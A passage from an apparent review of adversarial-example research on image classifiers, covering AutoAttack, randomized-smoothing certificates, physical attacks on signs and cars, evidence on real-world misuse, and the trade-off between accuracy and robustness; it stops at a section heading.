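If an attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images, the network's robust accuracy is at most 60%. A second attack leaves this upper bound at 60% if it fools the network on the same 40 images, but lowers it to 20% if it fools the network on 40 others. Further attacks can never raise the bound, so how close it is to the true figure depends on how good the attacks are. The result also depends on how testers combine the attacks. If they calculate accuracy separately for each attack and report the lower figure, they get 60% in both cases.

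Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, described in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the attack cannot fail the way attacks on distilled networks did. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes to square patches of the image. The settings are the same for every network, so designers cannot choose weak ones, even by accident. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on some networks, but at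 least one always worked well.

AutoAttack became the default test on *RobustBench* (2021), a public leaderboard with more than 120 models. Its use there is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because a fixed test can expose common mistakes without showing that a new kind of defence works. The leaderboard's organisers recognised that designers might overfit their defences to AutoAttack, as researchers do to a reused test set, so they restrict which models can enter and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy figure for each model.

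In 2024, a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" again showed the limits of a fixed test. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed classifying an image at several noisy resolutions and combining predictions from different layers of the network. They reported that the defence did well against AutoAttack. Within months, a group that included Carlini and Tramèr showed that its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients, the same problem found in the defences that had failed in the ICLR study six years earlier. Adaptive attacks removed most of the claimed robustness.

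A good attack can fail because of how it is programmed. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They gave every attack the same limit on computation and plotted the network's accuracy against the size of the change to the image. They then combined the best results from all the attacks into a single curve and scored each attack by how close it came to that curve, with 100% for a perfect match. The automatic version of projected gradient descent that AutoAttack uses scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A tester using the second library could have greatly overestimated a network's robustness with an attack considered reliable. The combined curve also comes from attacks, so even a score of 100%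 would not mean that an attack finds the smallest possible change.

### Certified robustness through random noise

Only a proof can guarantee a minimum robust accuracy. The layer-by-layer bounds of 2013 gave AlexNet such a guarantee, but only for input changes far too small to matter. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained useful guarantees for large networks by treating the network as a black box. At the time, theirs was the only approach shown to be feasible on ImageNet.

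Their method builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, runs f on each copy, and outputs the most common answer. This would completely solve the problem for the classifier with 1,000 narrow strips in the first section, because almost every noisy copy would miss the strips and g would output "A" even for an input inside one.

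Suppose that f gives its most common answer with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. No change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of normally distributed values lie. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.64.

With two labels, the formula has a geometric meaning. If the boundary of f is flat and a distance d from the image, noise changes f's label only when it moves the image more than d towards the boundary. The image therefore keeps its label with probability p_A = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary with the same probabilities allows a smaller successful change.

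In practice the probabilities must be estimated from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is above 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 3.2σ. The noise on a photograph with 150,528 values has a typical length of 388σ. Withstanding random noise therefore guarantees robustness only for the smoothed classifier, and only to changes more than 100 times smaller than the noise.

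Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a guarantee that no change with an L2 norm below 0.5 would alter the label. Within that limit, an attacker could change a single pixel value by 127 grey levels, but a change spread evenly over the photograph could move each value by only a third of a grey level. A change of one grey level everywhere, like the one that turned the panda into a gibbon, has an L2 norm of about 1.5 and falls outside the guarantee. So does a slight shift of the whole image, which alters many pixels by large amounts. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that smoothing with the noise that Cohen and colleagues used gives guarantees only for changes measured by the L2 norm. It also describes attempts to cover other kinds of change and several negative results about smoothing.

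The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong. The 49% comes from comparing the certified answers with the known labels of test images, which nobody has for a new photograph. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) applies the procedure to images that already fool a smoothed classifier, and uses the certified radius around each one to measure the attack's strength. Within that radius, the classifier is certified to give the same wrong answer.

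## Whether the attacks mattered outside the laboratory, 2016 to 2026

The attacks and defences described so far mostly dealt with image files, where the attacker sets every pixel the network reads. A car or a face scanner gets its images from a camera, so an attacker can usually change only the scene in front of the camera. Printing, lighting, distance and blur then change the pixels again. From 2016 researchers disagreed about whether adversarial changes would still work after this and, if so, whether anyone would bother to use them.

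### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran the first test with an office printer and a phone. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 classifier, printed them beside unaltered copies, and photographed the pages by hand in ordinary indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photograph and cut out each image at its original size. They took no steps to help the alterations survive being printed and photographed.

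They compared the fast gradient sign method with two attacks that take many small steps. One of these, the basic iterative method, only pushes the network away from the correct label, while the other pushes it towards the label to which it assigns the lowest probability. The table gives the classifier's accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 16 grey levels. Each row comes from 102 randomly chosen images.

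| Attack | Altered files | Photos of altered prints | Photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

An iterative attack was the most effective on image files but the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns in exact pixel values, which printing and photographing tend to destroy. In a separate test on 1,000 image files, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid as many as 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast undid few.

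The size of the change mattered too. When limited to changes of two grey levels, the fast method reduced accuracy on the photographs only from 65.7% to 54.5%. The clearest results therefore come from changes of 16 levels, which people may notice as faint noise. Kurakin and colleagues write that an attacker using the fast method with changes that large could expect the classifier to get about two thirds of the images wrong. That figure includes ordinary mistakes, since the classifier also got a fifth of the unaltered prints wrong.

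The camera always pointed almost straight at the page. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that nobody had tested these prints at more extreme angles and distances. Later attacks did better under the same easy conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes changes of 2 to 16 grey levels, designed to account for the printer and camera, that in many cases reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero. The test used only six images, but it suggests that the attacks of 2016 lost much of their strength because they did not account for the printer.

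In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. They could change only the pixels on the frames, but by a large amount, and they chose colours that a printer can reproduce. The system identified one male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the photographs, although success varied widely between wearers and targets. The photographs were taken head-on and close up, in steady light.

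### The objection that cameras move

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial attacks on stop signs fail because an approaching car sees the sign from many distances. They altered pictures of 100 stop signs with existing methods, allowing changes as large as 51 grey levels, and printed them on office paper. They photographed the prints from two distances and ran YOLO, a widely used network that finds and labels the objects in a scene, on the photographs. The table gives the share of signs YOLO found.

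| Printed signs | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. At a metre and a half it made no real difference, but YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so the comparison is less informative. When the researchers altered signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, however, the fast method was more effective from further away, cutting recognition from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres but only from 67% to 47% at half a metre.

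Lu and colleagues also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a car could therefore ignore occasional mistakes by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They asked whether anyone could make a change that fools a detector under most viewing conditions. If not, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

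Lu and colleagues tested existing attacks fairly, but their study was a poor test of what was possible, because none of the attacks they used was designed to work on a moving camera. Researchers whose defences failed had likewise tested them against attacks that weren't designed to get around those defences.

### Averaging over viewpoints

An attacker can account for movement by judging each candidate change on many views at once. For example, a camera might see an object from three distances. One change gives the attacker's chosen label a probability of 99% at the first distance and 1% at the other two, and another gives it 70% at all three. An attacker who tests only the first distance would pick the first change, but it averages about 34% across the three distances, compared with 70% for the second.

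Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this idea expectation over transformation. They look for an altered image x′ that makes

average over t of log P(target label | t(x′))

as large as possible while keeping the visible difference small. Each t is one way in which the world might transform the image before the network sees it, such as a rotation, a shift or a change in lighting. The logarithm penalises views in which the attack fails badly. For a solid object, t includes the whole process of drawing its painted surface from a given angle.

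On 1,000 flat images, with random changes of size, angle, position and brightness, Inception v3 gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time. For solid objects in simulation, the average was 83.4%. The researchers then 3D-printed two objects, choosing the target labels at random, and took 100 photographs of each from many angles:

| Object | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
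| Turtle, target "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, target "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier correctly labelled unaltered prints of both objects every time. When it did not classify the altered turtle as a rifle, it often gave a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster".

This answered Lu and colleagues' question about angles, but was less complete on distance. The turtle could face any way, but Athalye and colleagues planned only for camera distances from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The attack also required full knowledge of the classifier, and it was not guaranteed to work for views outside the range its designers chose. Covering a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object, and some of the altered objects had visible patterns. Athalye and colleagues wrote that they had shown "conclusively" that adversarial examples are a practical concern in real-world systems,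 but two printed objects and one known classifier are not enough evidence to establish that.

### Stop signs

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used a similar average on full-sized road signs. Because a camera may not record a difference of a few grey levels, they gave up on invisible changes and designed black and white stickers that resemble graffiti. They combined artificial transformations with real photographs of signs under varying conditions to capture effects that a simulation might miss.

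The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had trained themselves, with test accuracies of 91% and 95.7%. In the stationary test, they photographed a stop sign from 15 positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The stickers made the first classifier label the sign "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions, and a different set made the second label it "speed limit 80" from 12. In a second test, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame of the video. The attacks succeeded in 84.8% of the frames for the first classifier and 87.5% for the second.

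The researchers cut the sign out of each frame by hand, so these classifiers did not have to find it, and it stayed at roughly the same size and position in the image. When the researchers cropped less precisely, the first classifier gave a wrong label in about 90% of cases and the intended wrong label in about 70%.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that a car needs a detector, which has to locate the sign in a whole scene before it can label it. A detector never places its box exactly the same way twice, so the pattern has to work at many sizes and positions within the box. They ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos of the altered signs, and both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary stop signs.

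The result is sound but limited, because the stickers were designed to fool other networks. In December 2017, two months after making this objection, three of the four researchers answered it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) averaged over frames from videos of approaching signs and produced three patterns that reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when inserted into new videos. As printed signs, two of the three worked only occasionally. The third, which changed the sign's appearance most drastically, worked better. Fooling a detector from many viewpoints took a large change, although a tiny one was enough for a single image.

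By the end of 2017, researchers had shown that physical attacks could work despite movement, which the first paper by Lu and colleagues had suggested might rule them out. But these attacks generally relied on changes people could see, and the 2013 discovery had been surprising because the changes were too small to notice.

### Tests on cars

Researchers' own networks may differ from those in commercial products, whose designs are secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving. That year Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, reported that three small stickers on the road had led a Tesla on Autopilot to follow a nonexistent lane towards the side for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was not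 a realistic concern because a driver can take over at any time.

A demonstration on one car does not show how often such attacks work. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold there in 2023. They used published attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. They designed the stickers on public models and relied on these also fooling the cars' systems. First they checked that they could reproduce the original results. For example, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues succeeded 60.5% of the time on an academic model, compared with 63.5% in the earlier work.

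Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between models. For one of the two successful combinations, the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%, so results on academic models could also underestimate the danger to a particular car.

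Part of the explanation seems to lie outside the neural network. Wang and colleagues found that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have driven past it, which the researchers call spatial memorization. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

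A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a car has n independent chances to read a sign, and that the attack succeeds at each with probability p. It then hides a real sign with probability

pⁿ,

and creates a false one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 20, an attack that works at 90% of moments hides a sign only 12% of the time, while one that works at 10% of moments creates a false sign 88% of the time. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so these figures are not predictions for actual cars. But by Wang and colleagues' own measure, which accounts for the memory, some hiding attacks that had appeared to succeed about 50% to 90% of the time succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker knew the model.

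Eykholt and colleagues had likewise assumed that a car would take a majority vote over frames. An attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would easily win such a vote, but a car that remembers signs needs to recognize the stop sign in only one of the remaining frames. Lu and colleagues were therefore right that a complete system can withstand attacks that fool its network, although the same memory makes it easier to trick a car into detecting a sign that isn't there.

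The 6.67% figure is an average over combinations, but an attacker does not have to choose a combination at random. An attacker targeting a vulnerable model could buy the same car, try each method and keep the one that works. For the other models, every combination Wang and colleagues tried failed, so an attacker would have to develop a new attack.

### What real attackers are free to change

Other sceptics accept that the attacks work but doubt that real attackers need them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the most detailed case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Goodfellow, who had helped to start the field, co-wrote the paper. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" that do not correspond to any particular security problem. In the standard game, the attacker gets an image drawn at random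 and can change it only slightly. They ask which real attackers would face those limits.

They sort attackers by what they are free to do:

- Some must make a change that nobody could detect even with the original for comparison.
- Others can change an input visibly as long as its content survives.
- Others can submit anything that does not look suspicious, and need no original at all.
- Others can choose any input that carries the content they want, such as a piece of malware that still runs.
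- The last group has no restrictions.

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match belongs to the second group. He has to get the video past software that recognises copyrighted material, but his viewers want him to succeed and will accept a cropped picture or a large border. Gilmer and colleagues report that such evasion happens in practice, usually through large, obvious changes such as filming a television screen. A defence against changes of up to eight grey levels per pixel would not stop any of these methods.

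A disguise falls into the third group. A person who wears a mask to fool a face scanner has to look like an ordinary person to a guard, but the mask can change their face by any amount, because the guard never saw the face without it.

Even an attack that seems to require stealth may not need it. For example, an attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement so that people in the room hear nothing odd. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the disguise matters only if someone is listening and the assistant does not answer aloud, because a spoken answer would alert listeners anyway.

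They exempt from their objection research on spam and malware, where the limits on the attacker came from real cases, and research on small changes to inputs that has aims other than security. They also say that their scenarios are sketches, not complete analyses. They ask only that anyone who claims a security benefit for a set of rules describe at least one plausible attacker who would have to obey those rules.

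Nick Frosst of Google Brain pointed out that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign away. The security company McAfee made an older Tesla accelerate towards a speed 50 mph over the limit with only a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed-limit sign. The sign attacks by Eykholt and colleagues escape some of this criticism, because their stickers must avoid suspicion but only have to pass for graffiti. Most defences are tested against limited changes to pixels' grey levels, and those tests provide little information about attacks like these.

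### Documented malicious use

In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, several of them from security companies, argue that actual attackers defeat machine learning with simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. In one of their case studies, criminals got phishing pages that imitated well-known brands past a detector with tricks such as blurring or cropping the logo, which require no knowledge of the detector's gradients.

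A case in MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems, fits this pattern. Two people in China got past a tax system's face recognition by buying photographs of other people's faces, turning them into video and feeding it to the software in place of the camera's picture. They then used the access to issue false invoices. They deceived a neural network for profit by impersonating other people, and did not need to make small changes to an image of themselves.

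Researchers carried out all the attacks on turtles, signs and cars described above. There is little public evidence that criminals have used imperceptible, calculated changes to images against a working product. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a successful one can look like an ordinary mistake by the system. But spammers, phishers and video pirates leave plenty of traces, and the methods investigators find are mostly crude. On present evidence, tiny perturbations are a minor practical threat compared with simpler forms of evasion.

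### Why the second question stays open

Serban and colleagues distinguish two reasons for studying adversarial examples. Attackers might use them, and the examples show that a model is not robust. The sceptics' evidence mostly concerns the first reason, and depends on what attackers want, what else they could do, and what surrounds the network in a finished product. None of these factors changes the network's own answers, such as labelling an altered panda a gibbon.

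If nobody searches for adversarial examples, average error on a held-out test is the right measure for someone who only wants to know how often a classifier will fail on more images from the same source. But many researchers had also taken high scores as a sign that networks had learned what objects look like. Adversarial examples count against that conclusion whether or not anyone uses them in an attack.

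Lu and colleagues, who had doubted the threat most openly, also asked in their paper on standard detectors why a classifier does well on test images if adversarial examples are so common: "How does the test procedure 'know' not to produce adversarial examples?" They say the usual answer is that such images are very improbable but lie close to most ordinary ones. This is much like the 2013 paper's answer, and it does not depend on an opponent.

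The physical experiments bear on this second question even if nobody ever attacks a car with a sticker, because they show that not all adversarial errors are accidents of the digital file. Some adversarial changes depend on exact pixel values and disappear when a camera photographs a print, but the classifier got the turtle wrong in 98 of 100 photographs from different angles. Lu and colleagues had found it puzzling that an error could persist as the viewpoint changed, and suspected that the close cropping of the stop signs was responsible, but cropping cannot explain the turtle. The turtle is weaker evidence than the panda in one respect, because people can see that its shell has an odd pattern, but they still easily recognise it as a turtle.

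## Whether accuracy and robustness conflict, 2018 to 2026

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but the network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Without it, the network classified 95.2% of the unaltered test images correctly. With it, the network classified 87.3% of them correctly and had an accuracy of about 46% under attack.

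In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy at several L-infinity budgets. Each row of the table shows one CIFAR-10 network, which they attacked with the same budget they had used to train it.

| Budget, in grey levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.20% | – |
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
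| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

The ordinary network got less than 1% of images right under attack at each of the three budgets. Mixing clean images into the training recovered some of the lost clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack. With half of each batch unaltered and a budget of 8, clean accuracy was 84.72% and accuracy under attack was 37.56%.

Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. On digits with a budget of 0.1, the adversarially trained network was slightly more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one (99.36% against 99.31%). When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a small part of the digit data, adversarial training clearly improved clean accuracy, as Szegedy and colleagues had hoped in 2013. The benefit shrank as more training images were added, and with enough of them the ordinary networks did better.

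A similar pattern appears among networks that never had robust training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), by Dong Su and colleagues, compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve relating their accuracy to the size of the change needed to fool them. On that curve, the L-infinity change needed to fool a network with 80% accuracy is only about a third as large as for a network with 60% accuracy. Su and colleagues suggest that telling similar breeds of dog apart requires sensitivity to small differences, which an attacker can exploit. Eighteen networks are better evidence than the six digit-recognition models of 2013, but they also differ in design, so the comparison cannot show that higher accuracy caused the fragility.

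### A task in which the conflict is certain

To find out whether better training could avoid the loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which nothing can. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is a normally distributed number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

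With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√d = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls at least three standard deviations from its mean, so a classifier that uses this sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong feature.

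An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. This moves the expected value of their average to −0.03y, and the same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time. A shift of 0.06 cannot reverse the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this affects every possible classifier for the task. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

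δp / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the error rate on clean inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The limit exists because an attacked input can look exactly like an ordinary input with a different label, so the classifier can't tell them apart. The attack gives the weak features the distribution that normally belongs to the opposite label. In 95% of attacked inputs the strong feature is still right, so it indicates one label and the weak features indicate the other. The same disagreement occurs in the 5% of clean inputs where the strong feature is wrong.

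Suppose a classifier follows the strong feature in a share q of the cases where the features disagree, and makes no mistakes on clean inputs where they agree. Its clean error is then 0.05q and its robust accuracy is 0.95q, which is 19 times the clean error. If its clean error is 1%, then q = 0.2 and its robust accuracy is 19%.

More training data would not remove the trade-off, which exists even when all of these probabilities are known exactly. A classifier that follows the weak features is the better choice if nobody attacks, and it would always score higher on a held-out test. Tsipras and colleagues showed that ordinary training of a linear support vector machine produces such a classifier when the weak features are slightly more informative than in this example. Adversarial training instead produces one that uses only the strong feature and scores 95% with or without an attack.

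It is harder to establish whether photographs resemble this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Classifiers with ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while those with adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels and then gradually allowed weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports the mechanism in a simple case but does not show that the conflict is inevitable for photographs.

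People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that the two need not conflict. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore.

### Distances between image classes

In the artificial task, inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily similar. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of real images. They measured the L-infinity distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found, converted to grey levels from 0 to 255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's categories into broad classes such as dogs and insects.

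| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with contradictory labels.)

If every image of one class is at least 2r away from every image of another, a classifier can in principle be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the classification stays the same. In CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between images of different classes is 27 grey levels, more than three times the change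 attackers are usually allowed.

Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict is "not intrinsic" to image classification. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to separated classes. It also requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the distance between the two classes' averages in each weak feature, but the usual budgets are small compared with the distances in the table.

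This is a sound objection to calling the conflict inevitable, but the measurement does not show that a robust classifier could be learned from the data. It shows only that no two of these images are so similar that a classifier must get one of them wrong under attack. An L-infinity distance of 54 grey levels means that two images differ by that much in at least one pixel value, and almost any two separate photographs differ by at least as much. The distances would probably be just as reassuring if someone had assigned the labels at random. The ideal classifier also needs every possible image of each class, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee perfect results beyond the images they measured.

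In their experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 43.5% of the test images. The network could be both accurate and robust on images it had trained on, but its robustness did not generalize to new ones.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training so that a network relies less on peculiarities of its training images. On SVHN, dropout raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and its accuracy under attack from 54.17% to 57.90%. Both figures improved, so the network without dropout had not reached the limit of what was possible. On CIFAR-10, dropout improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

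### How much data robustness takes

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, including Tsipras and Santurkar, had already proved in 2018 that robustness can take more training data than accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, summarise the result. Each class forms a normally distributed cloud of points, and a single training example is enough to build an accurate classifier. A classifier that resists L-infinity changes of size ε needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

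ε²√d / log d,

where d is the number of features. The example serves as a rough guess at the centre of its class. In ordinary classification, the errors in that guess mostly cancel across the features. An attacker moves every feature in the harmful direction, so the errors add up instead, and only more examples can reduce them. Unlike in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, unlimited data would remove the conflict entirely.

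Prach and Lampert constructed a task in which the difference is far larger. Each input has many large features, each randomly +1 or −1, and a lookup table assigns a label to every combination of them. Each input also has a tiny feature that is positive for one label and negative for the other. A classifier that uses only the sign of the tiny feature is always right on clean inputs. But an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny change, and a classifier then needs the table to determine the label.

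With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, the proof requires 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these combinations. If each combination's label is arbitrary, a classifier can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6% on average. Someone who knew every combination's label could score 100%, so a robust classifier exists, but nobody could learn it from so few examples. Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed.

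Labels of photographs are not arbitrary in this way, so real images should need far less data. Prach and Lampert tested this by training on parts of CIFAR-10. They used networks whose layers cannot magnify changes to their input, which makes it easy to certify how large a change each answer can withstand. Each time they doubled the number of training images, the share of test images with a correct and certified answer rose by about five percentage points. The certificates covered changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.14. Training for longer on the same images helped much less.

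They also looked for counterparts of the tiny feature in CIFAR-10. They rewrote each image as a combination of 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much the images vary along them, and removed the 512 with the most variation. Only about 2% of the total variation remained, yet an ordinary network trained on the result classified about 85% of test images correctly. The last 1,024 patterns contain 0.02% of the variation, and an ordinary network using only these got about 39% right, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker can easily overwrite such faint patterns, so a robust network cannot rely on them.

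Finally, they removed the 496 patterns ranked just below the 16 strongest and kept the rest. This imitates the artificial task, which has strong and faint patterns but none in between. Ordinary training still reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached only 35%. This is good evidence that ordinary networks can get much of their accuracy from patterns too faint for a robust network to use. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also relied on a faint direction.

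Prach and Lampert call the amount of training data the main factor in robust performance. Their experiments support this for the methods and dataset sizes they tried, but improvement must eventually slow because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On MNIST, where scores were already high, it had begun to slow.

### Choosing the balance

The loss also matters. Prach and Lampert trained a single network design to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy by changing only the loss. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, turns this choice into an adjustable setting. It trains a network to reduce

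loss(x, y) + β × [largest difference between the outputs for x and x + r],

where r may be any change within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards giving the same answer to an image and its altered copies, whether or not that answer is correct. A higher β puts more weight on consistency.

Yang, Zhang and their colleagues trained networks with three values of β and attacked them with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

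| β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 92.27% | 79.90% |
| 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 90.75% | 82.28% |
| 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 88.92% | 82.13% |

On Restricted ImageNet, raising β in TRADES from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack, as expected. On CIFAR-10, the same change improved both. Raising β from 3 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet lowered clean accuracy without raising accuracy under attack. TRADES thus lets a designer look for a better balance, but the two kinds of accuracy do not trade off at a fixed rate.

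### Scores on the public leaderboard

Robust accuracy has risen considerably since 2017, though slowly in recent years. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a 2019 network by Yair Carmon and colleagues at 59.53% against AutoAttack, with pixel values changed by up to eight grey levels. The best score had passed 71% by 2023 and reached 73.71% in 2024.

On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, scores are much lower. As of April 2026, a network from 2023 still ranked first on RobustBench, with 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. The best entry from 2020 has 36.88% robust accuracy and 69.15% clean accuracy. A 2024 entry scores higher than the leader against AutoAttack, at 44.78%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to it cuts its robust accuracy to 42.25%.

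Some entries combine an ordinary network with a robust one, and their results suggest that part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. One of these, MixedNUTS, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, which is almost eight points above the leader on clean images and less than one point below it under attack. Its designers measured the robust accuracy with their own adaptive attack, so a better attack could still lower it, as happened with many earlier defences.

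### A predicted limit near 90%

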